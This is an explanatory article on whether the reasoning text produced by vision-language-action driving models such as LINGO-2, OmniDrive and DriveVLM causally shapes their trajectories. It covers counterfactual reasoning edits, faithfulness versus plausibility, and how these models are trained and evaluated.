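# How generated reasoning and driving actions are coupled in vision-language-action driving models

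## What it means for a driving action to depend on the words

A vision-language-action (VLA) driving model is a neural network that takes camera images and text as input and produces both language and a driving action, usually the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Wayve's LINGO-2, Waymo's EMMA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 are examples. The language is often a stated reason for the action, in a sentence or longer passage about the current scene and what the car is about to do. Developers hope that writing out reasons will make the model drive better, particularly in rare situations, and that passengers and investigators can read them to learn why the car did what it did. The text can only tell them this if it is connected to how the model arrived at the action.

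A car slows as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is present, and its dashboard screen reads "slowing for the pedestrian". Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, call a sentence like this a double promise that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian was a relevant cause of it. At least three causal arrangements would produce the same message.

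In a common-cause arrangement, the camera images cause both the braking and the sentence, but by separate routes, so deleting the sentence would not change the braking. A driving system with a separate commentary model is built this way, but a single network can also work this way.

If the text is a cause of the braking, the images lead to the sentence, and the sentence, perhaps together with the images, leads to the braking. If the model had written "road clear", the car would have kept its speed, or at least braked less.

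In an action-first arrangement, the model selects an action, such as braking, and then generates text that matches it. This can happen even when the model outputs its text before its trajectory, because its internal state may already determine the manoeuvre by the time it generates the first word.

Changing the text and watching the car can show whether the text is a cause of the action. It cannot show whether the text and action share a common cause or the action is chosen first and determines the text, because the action stays the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires changing the plan inside the network and checking whether the text changes. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studies the same problem in language models, groups these two cases together. It describes a model whose answer does not depend on its written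 steps as "explaining" a belief it already holds rather than reasoning its way to one.

### Trajectories and how researchers score them

A trajectory is a list of future waypoints. In the driving model that *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines, each waypoint has a position and a heading. A meta-action is a coarser label for the same manoeuvre, such as "decelerate" or "steer left". Besides camera images, many models receive ego history, which is the car's recent motion. The model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026), for instance, gets the past 1.5 seconds of the car's path plus its current velocity and acceleration, and predicts the next four seconds. Ego history matters here because a car that is already braking will probably go on braking, so a model can predict a good deal from that history alone, without using any text it has generated.

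Two distances compare trajectories. For waypoints $w_1, \dots, w_H$ and $w'_1, \dots, w'_H$, average displacement error (ADE) is the mean gap between corresponding points and final displacement error (FDE) is the gap at the end:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\lVert w_i - w'_i\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert w_H - w'_H\rVert$$

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s. If it keeps its speed, it will be 10, 20, 30 and 40 m ahead after one, two, three and four seconds. If it brakes evenly to a stop over those four seconds, it will be 8.75, 15, 18.75 and 20 m ahead. The two trajectories end 20 m apart (the FDE) and are about 9.4 m apart on average (the ADE). Researchers usually compute these distances between a model's prediction and what a human driver did. Manalu and colleagues compute them between two trajectories from the same model, before and after a change to its input. Used this way,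 the distances measure how much the change altered the trajectory, not whether the driving was good or bad.

Open-loop testing compares the model's predictions with a recorded drive, which the predictions cannot change. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that a displacement score can penalise a safe manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one. In closed-loop testing the model drives, typically in a simulator, so each action changes the next camera images and small errors can compound.

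Training usually runs in two stages, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) describes as standard for the strongest reasoning models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first teaches the model to imitate recorded trajectories and the text annotators attached to them. Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training then samples outputs from the model, scores them with a reward, such as one for low trajectory error, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

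### Writing the text first does not make the action use it

Write $x$ for the scene (camera frames, ego history and any text in the prompt), $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the action. A reason-then-act model samples its text from the scene, puts that text back into its own input, and samples the trajectory from both:

$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid r, x)$$

This looks like a statement that reasoning leads to action. It is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any pair of outputs whatever, including those of a driving system and a commentator that have no connection with each other. One could just as well write $p(a \mid x)\,p(r \mid a, x)$. The order of sampling does add something, namely a route by which the text *could* affect the trajectory. But nothing obliges the network to use the route. A network for which

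$$p(a \mid r, x) = p(a \mid x) \quad \text{for every text } r$$

is a perfectly legal outcome of training. Such a network has its own reasoning in front of it at the moment of action and drives as though the page were blank.

The equation must hold for every text, including texts the model would not write for the scene. In ordinary operation, the model's actions follow only texts that it would write itself. If it always writes "slow" when there is a pedestrian, the scene already determines the text, so the equation holds for everything anyone observes, even if the model's action depends on the word "slow". To distinguish the two kinds of network, someone has to create pairings that do not occur in ordinary operation, such as images of a pedestrian with the text "road clear".

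Foutter and colleagues define a faithful policy in a much stricter way. Each reasoning step must depend only on the step before it, and the action must depend only on the last step. Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must then produce a right turn, and no information from the scene can reach the action by another route and restore the original plan. A driving model whose action stage still receives the camera images does not automatically meet this definition.

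A language model's answer sometimes barely depends on the reasoning it wrote. Bao and colleagues replaced digits in the written working of GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, with random ones. Its accuracy on addition problems fell only from 78.2% to 76.4%. When they left the working alone and added a hint towards a wrong answer to the question, accuracy fell to 22.8%. The answers to addition problems therefore depended on the question and hardly at all on the written steps. On school word problems, however, corrupting the working cut the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. Whether the written reasoning affects the answer can thus vary by task within a single model.

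Some newer models depend more on their written reasoning, but not all do. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, found that giving DeepSeek-R1 random working cut its accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%. They credit RL on problems with checkable answers for strengthening the link, and report no such gain in models that had only imitated another model's reasoning. RL may not have the same effect in driving, because long multiplication is hard without intermediate steps, while a model can tell from the image how to respond to a red light.

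### When imitation favours a model that reads its own text

SFT penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded action. The lowest average penalty that any model could reach from the scene alone is the entropy $H(a \mid x)$, the uncertainty about the action that remains once the scene is known. With the text as well, the floor is $H(a \mid r, x)$. The difference between the floors is the conditional mutual information:

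$$I(a; r \mid x) = H(a \mid x) - H(a \mid r, x)$$

This measures how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about the action for someone who has already extracted everything relevant to the action from the scene. If the text doesn't reduce that uncertainty at all, a model that ignores it can reach the same penalty as one that reads it.

The quantity is small whenever the scene predicts the text, because $I(a; r \mid x) \le H(r \mid x)$. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this bound to robot arms that follow written instructions. They trained a model with the instructions hidden, and it succeeded on 24 kitchen tasks 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model given the instructions, because the objects on the counter showed which task to do. On another set of tasks, where the same scene allowed several jobs and the instruction was needed to choose between them, the model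 without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time and the model with them 97.4%.

Those instructions came from people, who know things that no camera can show. Reasoning that a model writes for itself comes only from $x$ and random sampling. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' mistakes in algebra, states the general result that text a fixed model generates from its inputs alone carries no further information about an unknown, given those inputs. A driving model's generated reasoning therefore adds no information about the road beyond what $x$ contains.

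This argument against the text has two gaps. The first is that during SFT, the text comes from an annotator or a larger "teacher" model, often one that has seen what the driver did next. Suppose a van is parked in the middle of a wide lane, and half of the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right. The scene leaves one bit of uncertainty, which a training label that reads "nudge left" removes, so imitation strongly favours a model that uses the text. On the road, the model has to write the label itself. It will pick left or right more or less at random and then follow what it wrote, so the text causes the trajectory in the way a coin toss can. Labels written with knowledge of the future can also make the reasoning worse. In a human-scored comparison, *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) found that reasoning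 from teachers who had seen the future path was less faithful to the causes in the scene, and more often contained severe hallucinations, than reasoning from teachers who had not.

The other gap is that $H(a \mid x)$ assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain the enemy's plans in full but are useless until someone decrypts them. Computation can create usable information even though it adds no information in the classical sense. Written reasoning may do the same for a driving network. A network of limited capacity may well learn to use the word "slow" before it learns to use a few dark pixels at dusk, because the word is easier to turn into a braking decision. Whether imitation rewards a particular model for reading $r$ therefore depends on whether $r$ carries information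 about $a$ that the model does not already extract from $x$. Text can look highly relevant without adding such information. *REV* (2022), which proposes a measure for written rationales, notes that a rationale can predict the right label very well and still supply nothing new to justify it.

My reading of the mathematics would be too strong if it predicted one outcome.

### Two models that always agree with their text

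Suppose a pedestrian is present in 500 of 1,000 scenes, and the human driver braked in exactly those 500. Two models, A and B, both write "slow" when there is a pedestrian and "keep speed" when there is none. Model A brakes when it detects a pedestrian, while Model B brakes when the text it has written is "slow". The car and the two trajectories are the same as in the earlier example, with the trajectories 20 m apart after four seconds.

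| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the braking | the pedestrian in the images | the word "slow" in its text |
| Scenes where text and action agree | 100% | 100% |
| ADE against the human driver | 0 m | 0 m |
| Scenes where swapping the text changes the action | 0% | 100% |
| FDE between trajectories before and after the swap | 0 m | 20 m |

Both models have identical values for everything that can be measured by observation alone. In each, text and action share one bit of information, which disappears once the scene is known. The models differ only in the last two rows, which come from a reasoning edit, in which an experimenter replaces the model's own text with an altered version and the model generates a trajectory from it. If changing the meaning of the text changes the trajectory while everything else is fixed, the action has causal dependence on the text. The agreement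 in the second row is reasoning-action consistency, which is a correlation. A reward for agreement, such as the one NVIDIA used in training Alpamayo-R1, would give both models the full reward. Foutter and colleagues argue more generally that a policy can generate fully consistent reasoning while computing the action along a pathway that bypasses that reasoning.

Real networks may be less clear-cut than A or B. Consider a model that brakes if it sees a pedestrian *or* if its text reads "slow". Swapping the text changes the action in 50% of scenes, all with an empty crossing, and the average FDE is 10 m. The text fully determines the action when the crossing is empty and has no effect when someone is on it, but a reader who saw only the average might conclude that it has a moderate influence everywhere. Edits to a real network's text also need a control, because the network may react to any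 change of wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

### Faithful, plausible and well driven

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper's standard example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful is those produced by an added component that learns from human-written examples to explain another model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because a rater who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn that a claim that a system is interpretable by construction needs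 the same testing as any other. This applies directly to models that write their reasoning before they act.

Causal dependence on the text is closely related to faithfulness, but a model can have one without the other. Model A's sentence "slowing for the pedestrian" is true because the pedestrian did make the car slow. However, the sentence has no effect on the car's speed. If the part of A that writes the text made a mistake, the action would not change to match, and the report would be false. Model B's action does depend on the word "slow", but its full sentence might still mislead. Perhaps B writes "slow" whenever there are zebra stripes on the road, and adds "for the pedestrian" because the training text usually did. Editing the text tests whether the action depends on the words. Testing whether the words give the real reason for the action requires changing the scene, such as by removing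 the pedestrian from the images.

Agreement between text and action does not measure how well a model drives. Suppose the text-writing part misses the pedestrian in 50 of the 500 scenes that contain one, and writes "keep speed". Model A brakes anyway, so its overall agreement with its own text drops to 95%, but nobody gets hurt. Model B keeps its perfect agreement and fails to brake in those 50 scenes. A trajectory that ignores the text can be good because the images and the ego history may already contain all the information the manoeuvre requires, and relying on text as well adds another possible source of error. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025), which trains a model to choose when to reason, reports that written reasoning mainly helps in complex scenes and may offer little in simple ones.

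Tang and colleagues distinguish three properties: whether the reasoning matches the scene, whether the action relies on it, and whether the car stays safe in closed-loop driving. Foutter and colleagues similarly distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, because training a network to write about scenes may improve its perception even if the finished model's actions don't depend on what it writes. Such a model may be the better driver for a passenger, but its text is less useful to an investigator trying to learn why the car braked. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

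They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter, because almost any explanation will fail on some input. For driving models, two natural measures of the degree of faithfulness are the share of scenes in which changing the meaning of the words changes the manoeuvre, and how many metres the trajectory moves.

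## LINGO-1 and LINGO-2: from a separate commentator to a model that drives and speaks

A developer can leave a driving network unchanged and train a second network to explain its driving. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built an early system of this kind in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), five years before the British company Wayve released its commentator LINGO-1. In their design, the driving can affect the explanations, but not the reverse.

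### An explainer attached to a finished controller

The controller in this system takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera, together with readings such as the car's speed, and predicts an acceleration and a change of course. It divides the picture into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and represents each region as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}_i$. An attention mechanism gives every region a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights summing to one, and the rest of the controller works from the weighted sum:

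$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{x}_i$$

A region with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to $\mathbf{y}$, so the weights map the parts of the picture that could have influenced the manoeuvre.

The explainer is a second network that writes a description, such as "vehicle slows down", and an explanation, such as "because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red". Its input includes image features and the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of supplying the image features. Under strong alignment, the explainer receives the controller's weighted sums. Under weak alignment, it computes its own attention map, and training penalises differences from the controller's map. In the version they call rationalisation, it computes its own map without that penalty.

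The penalty for weak alignment is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the controller's map $\alpha^c$ and the explainer's map $\alpha^e$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i \alpha^c_i \left(\log \alpha^c_i - \log \alpha^e_i\right)$$

If the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on the car ahead and 0.2 on a road sign, and the explainer does the opposite, the divergence is 0.83. It is zero when the two attention maps match. The researchers trained the controller and froze it before training the explainer, so the explainer's training could change only the explainer's map.

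Kim and colleagues call an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalisation if it justifies the behaviour after the event. They argue that a rationalisation may help passengers accept the car but is less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour. In one of their clips, the controller attended to the vehicle in front, and the aligned explainers produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalising version missed that vehicle and produced "because it's turning to the right".

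Even the introspective versions produce separate commentary. The text has no path to the controls, so replacing the explanation with any other sentence would not change how the car drives. The predicted action does feed into the text, which makes the arrangement action-first by construction. An experimenter could feed the explainer a false acceleration and check whether "slows down" changes to "speeds up".

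The alignment is also looser than "introspective" suggests, because it ties the text to where the controller's attention fell but not to what the controller computed from those pixels. An attention map that covers a junction fits "because the light is red" and "because a car is crossing" equally well. Kim and colleagues note that a region with high attention may have no effect on the output. They say a filtering step could remove such regions, but they left it for later work. They also trained the controller to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, which made the maps easier to read but the driving predictions worse. The mean error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s² at the setting that gave the best explanations, and to 5.02 m/s² at the strictest setting.

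The training text came from people who watched 6,984 clips of human driving and described, as a driving instructor might, what the driver was doing and why. Neither these annotators nor the network had driven the cars in the clips. Kim and colleagues concede that explanations gathered this way are often rationalisations themselves, and that nobody can obtain a human account of what a neural controller "was thinking". The explainer therefore learns the reason people usually give for a manoeuvre.

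Such reasons are partly predictable from the manoeuvre alone. On 165 clips whose action two annotators had described identically, their justifications scored 201 against each other on CIDEr, a measure of overlap in wording that gives rarer terms more weight. A justification taken from a different clip with the same action still scored 137. An explainer given only the fact that the car had stopped could therefore score fairly well by citing a red light.

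In the human evaluation, three judges rated the explanations for 250 clips. A majority accepted 165 (66.0%) from the weakly aligned version, 160 (64.0%) from the rationalising version and 156 (62.4%) from the strongly aligned version. The strongly aligned version has the tightest link to the controller but came last, though gaps this small could easily be chance. Both aligned versions scored higher than the rationalising one on automatic metrics, but these measure similarity to what human observers wrote. Neither evaluation compares the explanations with what happened inside the controller, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they test whether the explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

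### LINGO-1 and the driving model it described

Wayve introduced LINGO-1 in September 2023. The press release, *Robot car talk*, presents the model as an "open-loop driving commentator" that comments on driving scenes and answers questions about them. The model takes in camera footage and text, and at release it produced only text.

Wayve trained LINGO-1 on images, speech and driving actions from its own drivers in London, according to The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite*. The drivers spoke while they drove, so the training data includes their own reasons for their actions, which Kim and colleagues did not have. But these reasons concern human driving and contain no information about how Wayve's neural network drives.

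Wayve did not integrate LINGO-1's commentary with the driving model, as it confirmed in its April 2024 announcement of the successor model, LINGO-2. Coverage at LINGO-1's launch made the connection between the text and the car sound much closer. *Wayve pioneers new AI model for autonomous driving* (White, 2023), written for Wayve's investor Virgin, presented natural language as a way to understand the "reasoning and decision-making capabilities" of the company's AI driver. The Decoder described LINGO-1 as inserting textual logic between perception and action, which would make it a reason-then-act design. That description cannot be right, because the same article lists integrating LINGO-1 into the car's closed-loop system among the remaining technical challenges.

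Wayve did not say in its announcements whether the two networks shared any weights, for example in the layers that process images. Shared layers would make the networks more likely to make the same mistakes, such as missing a cyclist at dusk. But the commentary still could not affect the trajectory, so the two would at most have a common cause.

LINGO-1's commentary could still be informative about the scene. If it mentions a cyclist, one is probably visible in the footage, and a network trained on Wayve's data can recognise cyclists. If the car brakes and LINGO-1 generates the explanation that it is slowing for the cyclist, that explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, like an attentive passenger's guess about why a taxi driver braked. An engineer could also search for clips where the commentary and the driving disagree, since one of the two networks may have made a mistake.

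LINGO-1's commentary could not show which feature of the scene made the driving model brake. If the model braked for a shadow on the road while a pedestrian waited at the kerb, LINGO-1 might well write "slowing for the pedestrian", and a passenger would find that explanation convincing. Checking it would require an experiment on the driving model.

### What 60% of human accuracy refers to

Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer*, reported that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said the day after the launch that LINGO-1 was about 60% as accurate as human performance and that its accuracy had doubled in a month. The Decoder reported the same level as 60% of the accuracy of human drivers, which is easy to misread as a claim about driving. The figure can only describe LINGO-1's answers, because the model did not drive.

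Wayve published a test for such answers three months later. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 419,900 question-and-answer pairs about four-second driving clips. For part of the dataset, driving operators labelled moments when the car's behaviour changed, with notes such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". GPT-3.5 then turned the notes into questions and answers. The questions cover what is in the scene, what the car is doing and why.

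The evaluation set contains 500 questions, each with two answers written by people. A small text classifier receives the question, a human answer and the model's answer, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. The score is the higher of its two estimates:

$$S = \max_{j} F(\text{model's answer},\ \text{human answer}_j)$$

The classifier has no access to the video. Its ratings nevertheless track those of human judges closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across 17 models. People answered 96.6% of the questions truthfully, and GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, answered 59.6% truthfully. (Kendall's 60% may come from a different test, so the two figures are not necessarily comparable.)

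GPT-4V was not connected to any car's planner or controls, yet it gave acceptable answers to more than half of a test that includes questions about why the car acts as it does. Such a score therefore can't be evidence that a commentator has access to a driving model's decisions. A commentator with a perfect score would match what people write about the clips, even if Wayve replaced the driving model with a different one.

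### Highlighting the objects in the answer

In November 2023, Wayve added a "show and tell" feature to LINGO-1. When the model answers a question about hazards on a dark road, for example, it also marks the objects in the image that the answer refers to (James, 2023, *Wayve adds referential segmentation 'show and tell' capability to LINGO-1 VLAM*). Wayve extended the network and trained it on additional driving data so that it could produce the text and markings together. The company expected this to reduce hallucinations, because training could now push the model to respond only to objects it can locate.

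A viewer can check a highlighted pedestrian more easily than one mentioned only in words, because a highlight over empty pavement is obviously wrong. James also writes that the feature shows the focus of LINGO-1's attention. In the 2018 system, Kim and colleagues took their attention map from the controller, so it had at least some bearing on the driving. LINGO-1's highlights come from the commentator. A viewer can use them to confirm that a pedestrian is present, but not that the driving model responded to the pedestrian. LINGO-1 with this feature remained an open-loop commentator.

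### How LINGO-2 produces a trajectory and a commentary

LINGO-2, which followed in April 2024, drives the car. The press release, which Automotive World carried, describes it as a closed-loop driving model and the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* reports that the model followed a route, changed lanes, adjusted its speed to traffic and stopped at red lights.

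LINGO-2 has two main parts, a vision model and an autoregressive language model. The vision model converts the camera images into a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model processes. The system adds other inputs to this sequence, including the car's current speed and the active route, and passes it all to the language model, which generates its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. The language model predicts a driving trajectory and a commentary, and the car's controller follows the trajectory. Learning-Deep-Learning's *LINGO-2* (2024), an outside reader's technical notes, adds that the trajectory consists of waypoints rather than direct control actions.

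Whether LINGO-2's words influence its driving depends most on which output the model generates first. Wayve's announcement mentions a trajectory and a commentary but does not state their order. IoT World Today writes that the language model predicts a trajectory and "then produces commentary text". That suggests the trajectory comes first, but it is a trade publication's paraphrase, and the rest of the sentence is so garbled that "then" may originally have described the controller's step. LINGO-2 therefore cannot be assumed to be a reason-then-act model.

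Each possible order would call for a different experiment.

| If LINGO-2 generates | Can the commentary affect the trajectory of the same step? | Informative experiment |
|---|---|---|
| the commentary first | Yes, if the network uses it | Edit the commentary and measure the trajectory |
| the trajectory first | No | Replace the trajectory and check whether the commentary follows |
| both in parallel | No | Change the internal state and check whether both outputs change |

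If the model generates the trajectory first, the commentary could still be a good guide to what the car is about to do, since the model would have its own waypoints as input when it wrote "slowing down". It would be a less certain guide to why. The commentary from one moment might also stay in the model's input at the next, where it could affect later trajectories even if it comes too late for the current one. Wayve's description also leaves unclear whether this happens.

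### Following an instruction and following its own commentary

Wayve also presented LINGO-2 as a model that people could steer with language. In a press release in Automotive World, the company promised "a new dimension of control and customization" and also offered the model as a way to explain driving behaviour. The claims about steering and explanation are separate, even if both seem to involve language affecting the driving, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

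In the notation of the previous section, an instruction such as "pull over" is part of the scene $x$, because the model receives it before generating anything, and the commentary is $r$. An experimenter can test whether the car follows instructions by changing the instruction and checking whether the trajectory changes. If it does, $p(a \mid x)$ depends on that component of $x$. A reasoning edit changes $r$ and keeps all of $x$ fixed, including the instruction. A model can follow instructions perfectly even if editing its commentary has no effect on its trajectory. If LINGO-2 generates its trajectory before its commentary, such an edit cannot change the trajectory within the same step.

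A network also gains much more during training from using instructions than from using commentary it generates itself. At a junction where the images allow a left or a right turn, a passenger's instruction determines which is correct, much as instructions did for the robot arms that Lian and colleagues trained. LINGO-2's commentary adds no such information.

However, the commentary might influence the driving. A network that follows the instruction "turn left" has learned to turn words into waypoints, and it uses the same weights to process the words it generates. If its commentary comes before its trajectory, the phrase "turning left" might trigger the same computation. This is a plausible guess, which a simple experiment could test by inserting "stopping for the red light" into the commentary at a green light and checking whether the car stops. Wayve's announcement reported no such experiment.

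### Whether Wayve measured agreement

Wayve described LINGO-2 as a strong first indication of alignment between the model's explanations and its decisions. Learning-Deep-Learning repeats this description and comments that the claim "needs to be examined further". As evidence, Wayve offered only demonstrations in which the commentary fits the driving. It gave no figure for how often the two agree across a set of drives.

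Such a figure would need a baseline, because ordinary driving is monotonous. Suppose a car keeps its speed in 90% of moments, and a commentator with no view of the road writes "keeping speed" in a randomly chosen 90%. The commentary and the driving would agree in $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of moments by chance. Agreement on turns is no better as evidence in LINGO-2's case, because the model receives the route as an input. The route can produce both the left turn and the words "turning left" without any connection between the two outputs.

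Agreement between the commentary and the driving would be more informative when the route and current speed leave the manoeuvre open, such as when the car could either wait behind a stopped bus or pass it. Agreement in these cases would show that the model's two outputs reflect the same decision, which LINGO-1 could not guarantee. Using a single network for both outputs makes this more likely, and is an advance on a commentator with no link to the driving. But agreement still would not show that the commentary contributed to the decision.

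*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Wayve and the University of Tübingen, argues that answering questions about a scene is useful for driving only if the answers are aligned with the model's actions. Otherwise, according to the abstract, the answers "could be inconsistent with its behavior". This objection applies fully to LINGO-1 and, as far as the published evidence shows, also to LINGO-2. SimLingo aligns answers with actions through a training task, which is one of several methods for making actions follow words.

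### OmniDrive: the trajectory first and the reason afterwards

Commentary can be separate from driving even when one model produces both. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA and two universities, uses a single language model both to answer questions about driving and to plan. An image encoder processes the views from several cameras, a module called a projector converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates text. That text includes the waypoints, written as pairs of coordinates in metres.

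The two versions, Omni-L and Omni-Q, differ in the projector. Omni-L converts the image features with a small network and adds information about their 3D position. Omni-Q uses two sets of learned queries that collect information from the images and exchange it with each other. The detection queries predict the type and location of nearby objects, and the carrier queries pass information to the language model. In both versions, the language model is trained to predict the target text, so coordinates and reasons are part of the same task.

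One of the sample questions asks what the car's next action should be, and why. The target answer gives the coordinates of the recommended trajectory, then a sentence saying that this trajectory keeps the car in its lane and avoids obstacles. A language model generates text in order, so a model trained on such answers writes every waypoint before it begins the reason, and the reason cannot affect the waypoints. Text from earlier questions in the same conversation could still influence the trajectory if it stays in the input.

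Wang and colleagues produced the reasons by giving GPT-4 the trajectory that a human driver had followed, together with a label for the manoeuvre, and having it reason about why that trajectory was safe. Like the annotators in 2018, GPT-4 justified a manoeuvre that was already finished. Every reason of this type in the training data is a justification of a path that a person drove, so a model that learns from these reasons may write the same reassuring sentence after a bad trajectory of its own.

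Other parts of the dataset counteract this. Wang and colleagues also simulated manoeuvres that the driver did not make, such as accelerating into a left turn, and used rules to check them for collisions, red-light violations and departures from the road. GPT-4 turned the results into questions and answers about what would happen. They call this counterfactual reasoning, but it changes the trajectory rather than the reasoning, and the answers describe the consequences of that change.

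Text generated too late to influence a trajectory can still influence the network during training, because the same weights generate both. Omni-L's average collision rate in open-loop tests was 1.90% when its training included the questions and answers, and 3.22% when it trained on trajectories alone. That would make the text functional in Foutter and colleagues' sense, even though the reason given in an answer has no effect on the waypoints generated before it.

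Tang and colleagues warn that a written trace can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action. In OmniDrive, a single language model writes both the coordinates and the reason, but the order alone creates the same risk because its planning answers give the coordinates first. Putting the reason first would require different training answers but no new component, and the reason could then influence the trajectory.

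## DriveVLM and EMMA: describing the scene in text before planning

OmniDrive's planning answers give the coordinates first and the reason second. Two other systems from 2024, DriveVLM (from Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto) and EMMA (from Waymo), write about the scene before they write the first waypoint. Because they are reason-then-act models, their text can influence the trajectory. Both teams report that planning improved when the model wrote about the scene first. However, a model can improve in this way without using its own text, so the improvement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the better plan.

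### From a fallen bicycle to a list of waypoints

In *DriveVLM*, Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model with 9.6 billion parameters, to answer in a fixed sequence of steps. In one scene from their dataset, a bicycle is lying in front of the car, so the car has to change lanes. The steps below follow that scene, with illustrative wording.

The model first describes the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the available lanes, for example "sunny, daytime, urban, left lane free". It then names the critical objects, the few things most likely to affect the car, and gives each one a category and a box in the image, here "bicycle" and four numbers. A conventional detector looks for every object within range but recognizes only familiar categories. Tian and colleagues expect the pre-trained vision encoder to recognize rarer things too, such as debris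 and unusual animals.

In the next step, scene analysis, the model can describe an object's static attributes ("lying on its side"), its motion ("not moving") and any particular behaviour, such as a police officer's gesture. It then predicts how the object will affect the car ("blocks the current lane") and summarises the scene.

The last step, hierarchical planning, combines this summary with the route and the car's pose and velocity. The model first writes a sequence of meta-actions from a list of 17, for example "slow down, change lane to the left, go straight at a constant speed". It then writes a decision description, which adds what the action relates to and when it should happen, such as "move into the left lane now to pass the bicycle". Finally, it writes the waypoints as tokens in the same stream of text.

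By the time DriveVLM generates the waypoints, the word "left" has appeared in its input several times. An experimenter could replace the lane change with "stop, wait" and see whether the waypoints end behind the bicycle, but Tian and colleagues did not report such a test. They also scored the text and the waypoints on different data. For the text, they used their own dataset, SUP-AD, where GPT-4 compared the scene descriptions with human ones and an algorithm compared the meta-action sequences. DriveVLM scored 0.71 on scene descriptions and 0.37 on meta-actions, while GPT-4V scored 0.38 and 0.19. For the waypoints, Tian and colleagues used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 urban driving scenes. Neither result measures how often DriveVLM's waypoints carry out the meta-actions it has just written.

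The training labels encourage the model to use the meta-actions when it plans. Annotators could move back and forth through each clip, and they chose the meta-actions according to what the driver did next. If a bicycle, or a van parked in the middle of a wide lane, left room on both sides, the label "change lane to the left" would show which side the driver chose, so imitation would favour a model that reads the label.

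### What remains after a faster planner refines the path

A large language model is slow. In an early version of the paper, DriveVLM took 1.5 seconds per scene on NVIDIA's Orin in-car computer, while a conventional planner took 0.3 seconds. A car at 10 m/s covers 15 m in 1.5 seconds. Tian and colleagues therefore built DriveVLM-Dual, in which the language model supplies a rough trajectory at a low rate and a conventional planner refines it at a high rate:

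$$W_{\text{fast}} = \text{Planner}([W_{\text{slow}}, f])$$

$W_{\text{slow}}$ is DriveVLM's trajectory and $f$ stands for the planner's other input features. In this formula the planner receives waypoints but no text, so the text can affect the executed path only by changing the slow trajectory, which must then change the fast one.

How much DriveVLM's text affects the final path depends on the second-stage planner. An optimisation-based planner searches for the path that minimises an objective, and DriveVLM-Dual uses the slow trajectory as its starting point. If the objective has a single minimum and the search runs to the end, every starting point leads to the same path, so the text has no effect on it. The starting point matters when there are several local minima, for example one path to the left of the bicycle and another to the right. A search that begins on the left will usually stay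 there, so the text could determine which side the car takes, while the planner determines how much room it leaves.

A neural planner receives the slow trajectory as an input alongside $f$ and can learn to use or ignore it. The nuScenes results suggest that it uses the trajectory to some extent. VAD, a conventional planner, had an average displacement error of 0.37 m and a collision rate of 0.14%. DriveVLM alone did worse, at 0.40 m and 0.27%, but the two together reached 0.31 m and 0.10%. The slow trajectory seems to add something that VAD lacks, but these results don't show whether DriveVLM's text helped produce that trajectory.

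The refinement also changes the planned path. Three seconds ahead, DriveVLM's average error relative to the human driver's path is 0.68 m, and the combined system's is 0.48 m. If the combined system's slow branch is as accurate as DriveVLM alone, the triangle inequality implies that the slow and fast trajectories differ by at least 0.20 m on average at three seconds. The gap could be much larger, because two paths can be equally far from the human driver's and still far from each other.

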